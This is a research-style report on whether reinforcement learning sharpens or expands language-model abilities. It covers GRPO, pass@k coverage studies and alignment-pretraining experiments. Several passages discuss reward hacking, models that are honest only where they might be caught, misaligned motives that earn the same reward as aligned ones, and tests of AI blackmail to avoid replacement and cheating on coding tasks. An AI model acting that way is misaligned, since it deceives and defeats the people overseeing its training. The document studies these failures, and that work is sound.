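# Sharpening, expansion, and training AI models beyond what they can already do

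## How reward changes what a language model does

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, so that the tokens that came next in the text get more probability. The pretrained model can continue a proof or a piece of slander about equally well, because the training text contained both. Supervised fine-tuning then narrows this range by training the model to imitate good answers that the developers pick. Reinforcement learning, usually a late stage, needs no such examples. The model produces its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

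Researchers broadly agree that reinforcement learning makes models better at mathematics and programming, but they disagree about whether it mostly makes a model do reliably what it already did occasionally or builds abilities the model lacked. The answer matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment researchers would like to use reward to make models honest, or to make them better judges than the people who supervise them, and it is not obvious that a pretrained model does either of these things even occasionally. If it doesn't, and reward can only strengthen what a model already does, then reward cannot produce these behaviors. But if reward can build new abilities, it can also build strategies that nobody asked for.

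### Sampling, grading, updating

A model answers a question by drawing one token at random according to its probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating until the answer ends. Sixteen runs on the same question therefore give sixteen different answers, perhaps three of them right, and reinforcement learning depends on those differences.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes one large training run. At each step, the model produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, coding or logic. A program graded them by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the submitted code against test cases, and added a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Each step then adjusted the model's weights to make the better answers more likely, and the next step used the updated model. The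 model was shown no worked solutions during this training. Over 10,400 steps, its average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The grader is whatever assigns the reward. It can be a person, another model, or a check that a program can run, such as a unit test or a proof checker. A reward from such a check is called a verifiable reward. The choice of grader matters a great deal in practice, but it does not change the mathematics of the update.

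"Base model" here means the model as it stands before the reinforcement learning under discussion, whatever earlier training it has had. That earlier training can include reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes four stages in the training of the finished R1 model: fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, more fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and a second phase of reinforcement learning that added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. The base model for the second phase of reinforcement learning had therefore already been through the first three stages.

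### Why equal scores change nothing

The algorithm in that run was GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well an answer ought to score. GRPO does without the second network and compares each answer with the others sampled for the same question. If the rewards in a group are r₁ to r_G, then answer i gets the advantage

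Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If two of eight answers are right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages, though a clipping rule limits how far it can move any token's probability at once. All tokens in an answer get the same advantage, so a mistake in the middle of a solution that ends correctly also becomes more likely.

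Now suppose all eight answers are wrong. Every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Standard implementations set the advantage to zero in this case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. A variant used in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) skips the division, so the advantage is zero without a special rule. Either way, each answer's contribution to the weight update is multiplied by zero. The same thing happens if all eight answers are right, because each reward is 1 and so is the mean. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when every reward in a group is equal, the reward-driven part of the GRPO objective has the same value whatever the weights are, so its gradient is zero. If the developers have added a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model, only that penalty still affects the weights.

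A different algorithm would help little when every answer in a group is wrong. PPO could make the eight wrong answers less likely, but nothing in the scores would indicate which of the countless other answers to make more likely. Published fixes have the same limitation. The DAPO variant of GRPO, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) adopts, discards groups that are all right or all wrong. This saves computation, but the model still doesn't learn the hard questions. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several methods that derive a signal from other quantities, such as how spread out the model's token probabilities are. That may allow training to continue, but such a quantity contains no information about what a right answer looks like. A partial reward can do better where someone knows how to define one, but the model then learns whatever the partial reward measures. In the R1 setup, a group of wrong answers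 could still differ in format, and the update would then teach format.

The zero applies only to the group of attempts at one question. The model uses the same weights for all questions, so success on an easier problem can change how it handles a harder one. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) gives a small demonstration of both this transfer and its absence. Three small models had learned two operations on strings of digits separately but never in combination. In 64 attempts at each of 150 held-out combined problems, none of the models produced a full solution. After 150 GRPO updates, two of them still solved nothing, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, succeeded in about 48% of its attempts, averaged over three runs. The likely reason is that before training it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples, which was apparently enough to start from. Qu found this in the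 training logs only after seeing the result, so the explanation was not predicted in advance.

### The repertoire, and why it needs a budget

Because a language model samples its output at random, whether it can solve a problem should be judged by whether it succeeds within a practical number of samples. Merely having a non-zero probability of success is a useless standard. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that any model that gives every sequence a non-zero probability will solve every problem if it can sample without limit. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of tries.

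So let a model's repertoire be the behaviours that it samples often enough to be found within a stated sampling budget. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a task succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Coverage is the share of tasks in a collection that the model solves at least once in a large number of attempts. It can be far higher than the success rate of a single attempt. Brown and colleagues found that a small model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, an older family, solved none of the same problems even with 10,000 attempts at each.

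The formula makes it easy to see how much depends on the budget.

| Chance of success per sample | At least one success in a group of 8 | In 8,000 samples | In 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 99.97% | almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.8% | 63% |

If a model succeeds once in a thousand samples on average, a group of 8 contains no success 99.2% of the time, which leaves GRPO with no success to reinforce. But 8,000 samples almost certainly contain at least one. Whether a behaviour counts as part of the model's repertoire therefore depends on the number of samples. At a success rate of one in a million, even 8,000 samples contain a success only about 0.8% of the time, so for most purposes the model effectively lacks the behaviour.

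The sampling budget of a training run depends on whether the model has to find a solution to one question or a habit that helps on many. The R1 run described above sampled about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps, but it went through its question set only 1.6 times, so each question got about 26 answers on average. A solution that works for only one question, and that the model finds once in a thousand tries, would most likely never have appeared. A general habit such as re-checking arithmetic can help on any question, so it could have appeared usefully in any of the 5.3 million answers. Even at one in a million, it would have appeared about five times. These estimates assume fixed probabilities, although each training update changes the model and therefore the probabilities. Training with reward is therefore much more likely to find general habits than solutions to particular questions.

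Sharpening is training that makes behaviours already in a model's repertoire more frequent, and expansion is training that adds behaviours to that repertoire. Both definitions depend on the stated budget. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses "sharpening" more narrowly, to mean making a model favour the answers it rates highest itself, with no outside grader.

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, attribute sharpening to a "rich-gets-richer" effect. When the model samples a successful solution, training makes that solution more probable, so the model samples it more often and training reinforces it again. Other routes to the same answer become less probable, even if they were just as good.

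Researchers commonly distinguish sharpening from expansion by plotting pass@k for a model before and after reinforcement learning. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) plots these curves from k = 1 to k = 512. It treats curves that meet at large k as a sign of sharpening, since the earlier model can match the trained one given enough tries, and a lasting gap as a sign of expansion. Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up with the trained models and then overtook them as k increased, which is the best-known evidence for the sharpening view.

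One weakness of this method is that when answers are short and k is large, a model can get them right by luck. Brown and colleagues report that Pythia-160M, a very small model, reached the right final answer on 57% of a set of mathematics problems within 10,000 tries, compared with 0.27% in one try. This doesn't establish that the model can do the mathematics. Qu therefore treats pass@k as one proxy for the ability to produce complete solutions and recommends checking a sample of the reasoning by hand.

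The other weakness of pass@k is that it cannot be estimated directly for k larger than the number of samples drawn per problem. The standard method, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), takes n samples, c of them correct, and estimates pass@k as one minus the chance that k answers picked from the n without replacement are all wrong. This works only up to k = n. Extrapolating further requires assumptions about how many very hard problems the test contains, and the samples are not enough to check those assumptions. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, calculated the resulting uncertainty using public data with 10,000 samples per problem. If the experimenters had drawn only 16 per problem, the failure rate at k = 1,000 would have been uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and by more than 2,600 in the worst.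 Reducing this uncertainty requires more samples per problem; adding problems does not help. A gap between two curves at k = 512 therefore does not show whether they would meet at k = 100,000.

### Where the optimum lies, and whether training gets there

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, they often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. They then maximise the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger β penalises movement more heavily. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers and loses the variety of ordinary language.

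With the penalty, the best possible model has a simple form. Write π₀(y) for the old probability of an answer y, π(y) for the new one and R(y) for its reward. Differentiate the objective with respect to π(y), under the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and set the result to zero:

R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0,

where λ is the constant that enforces the condition. Solving for π(y) gives

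π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

The new probability is proportional to the old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) observes that the same formula holds for human preferences and verifiable rewards, since only the source of the reward differs.

One can easily read this as a proof that reward merely reweights. Nothing in the formula creates an answer, and an old probability of exactly zero stays zero. But the factor can be enormous. Suppose that the correct behaviour has an old probability of one in a million, that it earns 1 where everything else earns 0, and that β is 0.05. The factor for the correct behaviour is exp(20), about 485 million, so its weight is 485 against a weight of almost exactly 1 for everything else put together. Its share is 485/486, or about 99.8%. The optimum takes something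 that the model practically never did and makes it nearly universal. (With β at 0.1 the share would be only about 2%, so the setting matters.)

DeepSeekMath set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.04. R1 used 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty never held the model near its starting point for long. Some recent recipes, including the one in *LEEPS* (2026), set β to zero. GRPO only approximates the penalised objective, so the formula can't be relied on to predict what these values will do. Still, it seems unlikely that the penalty is what prevents rare behaviours from becoming common.

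The limit comes from the search, because the optimum may favour a behaviour that sampling never finds. A run that samples in groups of 8 would produce a one-in-a-million behaviour in about one group out of 125,000, and until then every score is the same as it would be if the behaviour were impossible. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to get close to the right one, and missing a behaviour because it is never sampled is the second kind of failure.

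The formula also has a gap in the other direction, because it treats every answer as a separate entry in a list, each with its own probability. In a neural network, training that changes the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. This can raise the probability of a behaviour the model has never produced from negligible to merely low, so that the model eventually produces it and ordinary reward can reinforce it. Whether this happens often enough to matter is an empirical question, and the answer seems to depend in part on which component skills the model already has.

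### Three targets and three obstacles

Mathematics and code are convenient test cases because programs can check the answers. Alignment researchers care more about three qualities that are harder to check. The first is honesty, which means asserting what the model's own information supports, admitting what it does not know, and not creating a false impression in other ways. The second is the ability to do original research, which means producing new, valid results, including results about how to make AI systems safe. The third is better judgement than its supervisors have, which means being right in cases where the people training it would be wrong.

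Reward can miss such a target for quite different reasons. The categories below are original to this report.

**The model never produces the behaviour.** This is the search problem described in the preceding pages. Drawing more samples can solve it in principle. So can anything that makes the behaviour likely enough to appear in the number of samples available, such as easier practice problems or further training on chosen text. Original research seems most exposed to this problem, since a model presumably won't produce a finding that nobody has made once in eight attempts.

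**The model produces the behaviour, but the grader cannot recognise it.** Brown and colleagues sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems and found at least one correct answer for 82.9% of them after 100 samples and for 98.44% after 10,000. When they used two common methods, majority voting and a learned scoring model, to pick the answer, the best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range. Training with such a grader would reinforce the wrong answers it selects.

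A grader can also mislead training. DeepSeek did not use learned graders for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. This is called reward hacking, earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. For the same reason, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second training phase. Reward hacking is also an obstacle to training a model to have better judgement than its supervisors, because the supervisors either are the graders or built them, and the cases of interest are those in which the supervisors are mistaken.

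**The model produces the behaviour and gets the reward, but from a motive the grader cannot detect.** "Motive" here means whatever process inside the model produces the behaviour and determines what the model will do in new circumstances, which need not resemble a human wish. One model might report a failed experiment because its reports follow the evidence, and another because the setting resembles those in which false reports get caught. Both write the same sentence and get the same reward, and the update strengthens whatever process produced the sentence. The two models behave differently only where no one is checking. R1's accuracy reward had the same limitation in a harmless domain. It depended only on the final answer, so a sound derivation and a lucky guess got the same reward. Extra samples don't solve this problem, and neither does a more accurate grader that judges only the output.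 The problem is most serious when the target is honesty, because honesty depends, at least in part, on why a model says what it says.

The obstacles can combine. For example, a new research idea may be both very rare and hard for a grader to tell from a plausible mistake. Unwanted strategies face fewer obstacles. Reward hacking requires only that the model finds the exploit once within the budget and that the grader rewards it.

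## The view that reward only selects among existing behaviours

Some researchers think that reinforcement learning gives a language model almost no new abilities and only makes some of its existing behaviours more frequent. Yue and colleagues write that the reasoning abilities of the trained models they studied "originate from and are bounded by the base model".

Reinforcement learning has produced new abilities in other domains. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, started from random play and improved until it surpassed the best human players. Yue and colleagues argue that language models differ because there are vastly more possible texts than possible Go moves, so a model that started from random output would practically never earn a reward. Developers therefore start from a pretrained model, whose existing tendencies determine what it samples. Answers that stray far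 from those tendencies are mostly nonsense and score zero, so training pushes the model back towards what it was already likely to write.

If this is right, developers who want a behaviour have to put it into the model before reinforcement learning starts. They can do so through pretraining, through midtraining (further training on chosen text between pretraining and reinforcement learning), or by having the model imitate a better one. Imitation requires a better model, which is a problem if developers want judgement that no available model has.

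### Coverage before and after training

Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against versions that other researchers had trained on mathematics problems using GRPO, with rewards only for correct answers. They gave both versions the same prompt without worked examples and drew up to 1,024 answers per problem. The base models overtook the trained ones after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Programming and visual mathematics gave similar curves. The programming result is useful because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

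To check whether the base model had reached correct answers in mathematics by lucky guesses, the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest questions it had solved. It had produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such questions in a set of school problems, and for five of six on AIME 2024, excluding one ambiguous case.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved, because a trained model with a lower total could still have learned to solve some that the base model could not. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

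They also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found them about as probable as the base model's own more typical answers. We would expect this if reward only selects among existing behaviours, but the test used just two problems with 16 answers each, so it is weak evidence.

The evidence that training shrinks coverage is weaker than the evidence that it fails to extend it. In their own training runs, Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B. On held-out competition problems, the base model solved 69.1% within 256 attempts. Three of the six trained models matched it or did very slightly better, as did most of them on an easier test. Longer training with GRPO did lower the 256-attempt figure, from 68.3% after 150 steps to 63.9% after 450. But the more robust finding is that coverage changed little while single-attempt accuracy rose from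 10.2% to between 24% and 28%, depending on the algorithm.

The trained model loses some coverage because its answers are less varied. Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random, until its output was as varied as the base model's. This raised its coverage slightly, but the base model's was still higher. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 also raised the trained model's coverage slightly.

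By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 clearly outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitation can introduce reasoning patterns that reward does not. One might object that R1 learned much of its own reasoning through reinforcement learning, so the same question arises about R1. A defender of the selection view would have to say that R1's far larger base model already contained those patterns, which this experiment did not test.

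Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, used larger budgets of 1,024 to 16,384 samples per problem, depending on the test. They separately counted gains and losses in a model's "empirical support", which is roughly the set of correct answers in its repertoire. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, had gone through an unusually long run of reinforcement learning designed to keep it exploring. It kept 2,388 solutions that its base model could find, lost 175 and gained 48.

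Some of those changes must be chance, because a solution that a model samples only rarely may turn up in one batch of samples and not in the next. But if they were all chance, gains and losses should have been about equal. Losses exceeded gains in all eight models that Wu and colleagues tested, though for several by only a handful of solutions. The gains weren't all chance either. On a few puzzle tasks, including one about colouring graphs, Wu and colleagues report that the trained model reliably reached solutions that the base model practically never found. They treat these results as exceptions, but if the gains are real, they rule out the strictest version of the view, in which reward never adds new behaviours.

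### The same test on agents

Mathematics and programming are perhaps too easy a test for the selection view. Pretraining text is full of both, so it isn't surprising that a base model can already solve many of the problems. It contains far fewer tasks in which a model has to call tools, read the results and continue over many turns. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) chose such tasks for this reason in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*. They compared 14 base models from four families, with 3 to 35 billion parameters, to the finished versions their developers released.

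A base model has no fixed format for calling a tool, so the researchers wrote a small program that listed the available tools in the prompt, explained how to call one, and converted the model's text into an actual call. It contained no solved examples. On one of the three benchmarks, six of the eight base models they checked scored zero without this program. With it, the eight models solved an average of 49% of the tasks within 32 attempts, so most of their apparent inability was due to format.

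The clearest case is Google's gemma-4-31B on WebShop, a simulated shop where the model must find and buy a product that matches an instruction. Only a complete match counted as a success. Each version made 128 attempts at each task.

| gemma-4-31B on WebShop | Base model | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on every attempt | 0.0% of tasks | 26.0% |
| Succeeded on some attempts | 87.6% | 30.0% |
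| Failed on every attempt | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The base model completed 87.6% of the tasks at least once, and the released model completed 56.0%. The base model was ahead after about three attempts. The smallest Gemma base model that Oh and colleagues tested had not overtaken its released version after 128 attempts. They found a similar trend in other model families, and suggest that larger models have a larger number of rare but useful behaviours to lose.

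To summarise all these comparisons, they introduce a measure of how much a model benefits from repeated attempts:

S(K) = the sum, over k from 1 to K − 1, of (pass@K − pass@k), divided by (K − 1)(1 − pass@1).

The "sharpening tax" is S(K) for the base model minus S(K) for the released model. At 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, so later training had reduced the benefit of repeated attempts in those cases.

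Training did not necessarily reduce coverage in all 36 cases. Suppose a base model succeeds on every task with probability 0.1 per attempt, and training raises this to 0.5. Both versions solve practically everything within 128 attempts, so no coverage is lost. But S(128) falls from about 0.079 to 0.016 because the trained model needs fewer retries, and the tax is about 0.063. An improvement with no loss of coverage would therefore count among the 36. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the tax combines lost coverage with faster success. Success rates, such as those in the WebShop case, are better evidence for the selection view than the count of 36 out of 42.

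Another limit is that some of the released models have a thinking mode, in which they write out long reasoning before acting, and the main comparison had it switched off. Oh and colleagues repeated the test with thinking switched on for two large models on one benchmark. The released models improved, but the base models still caught up. This check is narrow, but it is useful because long reasoning is much of what reinforcement learning is supposed to teach.

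The developers also haven't fully disclosed how they trained the released models. The recipes probably mix imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning in unknown proportions, so we can't tell from these comparisons which of them caused the loss. The small training runs that Oh and colleagues did themselves are more informative about the cause. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 200 steps on two puzzle games, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into holes), with five runs for each combination of game and algorithm. The table gives the averages, along with the results of Yue and colleagues' longest GRPO run on held-out mathematics problems.

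| Experiment | One attempt, before → after | Many attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues: mathematics, GRPO | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% (256 attempts) |
| Oh and colleagues: Sokoban, PPO | 20.7% → 46.5% | 76.6% → 55.0% (128) |
| Oh and colleagues: Sokoban, GRPO | 20.7% → 36.5% | 76.6% → 55.3% (128) |
| Oh and colleagues: FrozenLake, PPO | 26.3% → 63.7% | 89.1% → 74.1% (128) |
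| Oh and colleagues: FrozenLake, GRPO | 26.3% → 63.4% | 89.1% → 77.8% (128) |

In the two games, reinforcement learning alone clearly reduced coverage, although a different sampling method during training recovered part of the loss. The evidence that common training recipes narrow what a model does is fairly strong, but it is much weaker evidence about what reward can do in principle, because training that isn't designed to find new behaviours will rarely find any. Experiments on combining skills have tested what reward can do more directly. Oh and colleagues leave open whether heavier reinforcement learning does more. They cite the researcher Nathan Lambert, who holds that base models set most of a finished model's potential but thinks this may be truer of light training than of the heavy training at leading companies.

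### How a head start grows

If the selection view is right and the model already has several behaviours that earn the same reward, the rich-get-richer effect that Setlur and Kumar describe favours whichever was most common at the start. Geodesic, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, England, derives this effect from a small mathematical model.

The model chooses among three behaviours. Each has an adjustable score θᵢ, and the scores determine the probabilities:

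πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂) + exp(θ₃)).

If behaviour i earns rᵢ, the average reward is r̄ = π₁r₁ + π₂r₂ + π₃r₃. Training moves each score in the direction that raises this average, which works out as

change in θᵢ ∝ πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

The size of the update to a behaviour is its advantage times its probability, so a common behaviour gets a larger update than a rare one with the same advantage.

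Now let behaviours 1 and 2 both earn r, while behaviour 3 earns less. From the formula for the probabilities, log(π₁/π₂) = θ₁ − θ₂. Subtracting the two updates gives

change in log(π₁/π₂) ∝ (π₁ − π₂)(r − r̄).

As long as the model still sometimes produces behaviour 3, the average is below r and the second factor is positive. So if behaviour 1 starts out more common than behaviour 2, the ratio between them keeps growing, even though both receive the same reward.

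The effect can be large. If three behaviours start with probabilities of 20%, 10% and 70% and earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0, behaviour 1 is initially twice as common as behaviour 2. Under these equations, it is about 14 times as common by the time behaviour 3 has fallen to 1%.

Real training samples a limited number of answers at each step, so chance affects the result. In Geodesic's simulations, two behaviours that were equally rewarded and equally common at the start often ended up differing greatly in how common they were, because one happened to appear more in the first few steps and the same feedback then widened the gap. Larger samples and smaller updates reduced this effect.

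#### A faithful solution against a hack

Geodesic then gives the three behaviours unequal rewards. The first, the faithful solution, attempts the task properly and works on 80% of tasks, so it earns 0.8 on average. The second is a hack that earns full reward every time without doing the task, and the third earns nothing. The hack takes over if it starts out as common as the faithful solution, but if it starts out rare enough, the model learns the faithful solution first.

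The hack doesn't stay rare. Once the model nearly always attempts the task properly, the average reward is about 0.8, and the hack has an advantage of about 0.2. It grows slowly because it is rare, but in this model it always takes over if training goes on long enough. Once the third behaviour has gone, the share h of hacks changes at a rate proportional to 0.4h²(1 − h)², so a hack that starts at 0.1% takes about nine times as long to reach half of all attempts as one that starts at 1%. A good starting point therefore delays the hack, perhaps for long enough if the training run is short, but the hack still gets more reward. With limited samples, the hack may also turn up early by luck, even from a starting point that looks safe in the exact equations.

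#### Motives that earn the same reward

In a third version, the model chooses among motives, and the reward for a motive is the average reward of the actions it produces in training. An aligned motive and a misaligned one earn the same reward, like the two motives for reporting a failed experiment described earlier. Actions produced by an ineffective motive mostly fail. The mathematics is the same as for two equally rewarded behaviours, so the more common of the two successful motives increases its share relative to the other.

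Geodesic ran this version from several starting mixtures of the two motives. The runs had indistinguishable success rates during training, but only the run that started with more of the aligned motive behaved well in situations that training had not covered. If real training works like this, the starting mixture largely determines which motive becomes dominant.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) illustrates this view with a language model that mixes two policies, labelled Alice and Bob. Reinforcement learning on Bob's set of questions raised the model's accuracy on that set, but its accuracy on Alice's set fell to 0%, although the underlying questions were identical. By the end, the model almost always acted as Bob. The researchers interpret this as evidence that training had selected a policy and that the model had not lost the ability to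 answer. Because they built the mixture deliberately, the experiment shows that this can happen in a language model, but not whether ordinary models contain such clearly separate policies.

Geodesic says that the toy models do not prove that the same effects occur in language models. The toy models have three options, one task, and a separate adjustable score for each option, whereas a language model uses the same weights for everything. Assuming exactly equal rewards may also favour the misaligned motive, because a model that only pretends to be honest might slip occasionally during training and earn slightly less. Geodesic suggests that an honest motive could then become more common even if it started out much rarer. Nobody seems to have measured how often real motives earn exactly the same reward.

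### Shaping the model before reinforcement learning

If reward selects among a model's existing behaviours and increases the lead of those that are already more likely, alignment researchers should work on the model before reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic has made this its research programme. It argues that long reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities may be the most important source of misalignment, and that the resulting misalignment may be hard to remove afterwards. It therefore wants to find out how far a model's starting point can protect it from becoming misaligned during this training.

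In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Geodesic, tested the first step of this argument, that text about AI changes how a model expects an AI to behave. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more got ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and acted either well or badly. The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios.

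| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, scenarios without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a very large effect, which carried over to scenarios that the researchers had written no documents about. Documents about bad behaviour had much less effect. Choosing randomly between two options would give 50%, so the ordinary model may have started with only a weak preference, and the documents may have given it a stronger one.

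The effect also persisted after some later training. Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same imitation and preference training. When then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training gave most of the benefit, with a final misalignment rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. Adding the documents lowered average performance on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

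One result fits the head-start explanation badly, because how often a behaviour occurred at the start did not determine how often it occurred at the end. The model with the bad documents began as the worst of the four, but after the later training it chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. They did not test reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training the argument is mainly about.

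In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI and another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and left a third unchanged. All three then went through imitation and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

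On the multiple-choice scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller, and they shrank further on the scenarios without matching documents. OpenAI also notes that the harm from the bad documents tended to disappear during the reasoning training.

The documents' content mostly stopped mattering on seven tests of conversation, which covered things like deceiving users, following OpenAI's published rules for its models, and blackmailing a person to avoid being replaced. The two models with extra documents did about equally well on five tests. The model with the good documents did better on the blackmail test, and the model with the bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the model with no extra documents on all seven, so training on documents about AI alignment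 may have helped whether or not the AI in them behaved well.

In the last group of tests, the models acted as agents, for instance on programming problems they could only pass by cheating. Averaged over these tests, the three models did not differ significantly. The model with the good documents did best on two tests and worst on another.

Reinforcement learning itself seems to have had the larger effect on the conversation tests. Scores on all of them except blackmail improved as it went on, even though the researchers rewarded the model for reasoning tasks and included no safety training. This counts somewhat against the idea that the model before reinforcement learning largely determines how aligned it ends up.

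The selection view can still accommodate the result. The documents may have taught the model which option an AI in a story picks without creating a disposition that affects how it writes code, which would have left little for reward to preserve. Or they may have created such a disposition, and the later training overrode it. OpenAI's experiment can't easily separate these possibilities, because its published comparisons on the conversation and agent tests don't isolate what each model would have done as an agent before the reasoning training. The researchers also used a single set of documents, about 340 million tokens, and say that more data, different data or earlier training might work better.

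Geodesic now accepts that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through the kind of later training that companies use. It is testing combinations of midtraining and imitation on a 120-billion-parameter model, which it then trains as an agent with reinforcement learning. In related work, Edward James Young and his colleagues accept that a model may learn some bad behaviour and try to limit where it appears. They midtrained a model of the same size on documents describing AI systems that are misaligned only in a specially marked mode, and report that this can control where misalignment generalises.

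## The view that reward can build new behaviours

Other researchers think that reward can teach a model behaviours it doesn't already have, and that the usual experiments are a poor test of this. A short training run on problems the model can already partly solve gives it little chance to find anything new. These researchers therefore train for longer or choose problems slightly too hard for the model. Some build artificial tasks so that they know what the model has already been trained on.

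### Longer runs and harder practice

Liu, Diao and colleagues made the best-known claim of this kind in *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual. They report that on many tasks the base model never produced a correct solution, however many samples they drew, while the trained model succeeded every time. They say such gains require enough training time and tasks unfamiliar to the model. Wu and colleagues' test of a later version of the model lends the claim some support, because that version solved some puzzles that the base model practically never solved.

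A model that fails every sampled attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. After K independent failures, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/K), at 95% confidence. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this limit is about 1.2% after 256 failures. After 1,024 failures, it is still about 0.3%.

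The title of Cai and colleagues' paper answers the question in Yue and colleagues' title. Because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, Cai and colleagues use a curriculum, a planned order of practice, with three rounds. In each round, they sample up to 256 answers per training problem to find the problems the model can barely solve or can't solve. They fine-tune the model on a teacher model's solutions to 20 to 43 of these. Then they run GRPO on a mix weighted towards hard problems, with enough solvable ones to produce some reward.

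The curriculum was tested on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of mathematics problems. On average, it raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models left 538 problems unsolved, counting a problem once for each model that failed on it. The curriculum versions solved 226 of these and failed on 38 that the base models had solved, a difference too large for chance alone to explain.

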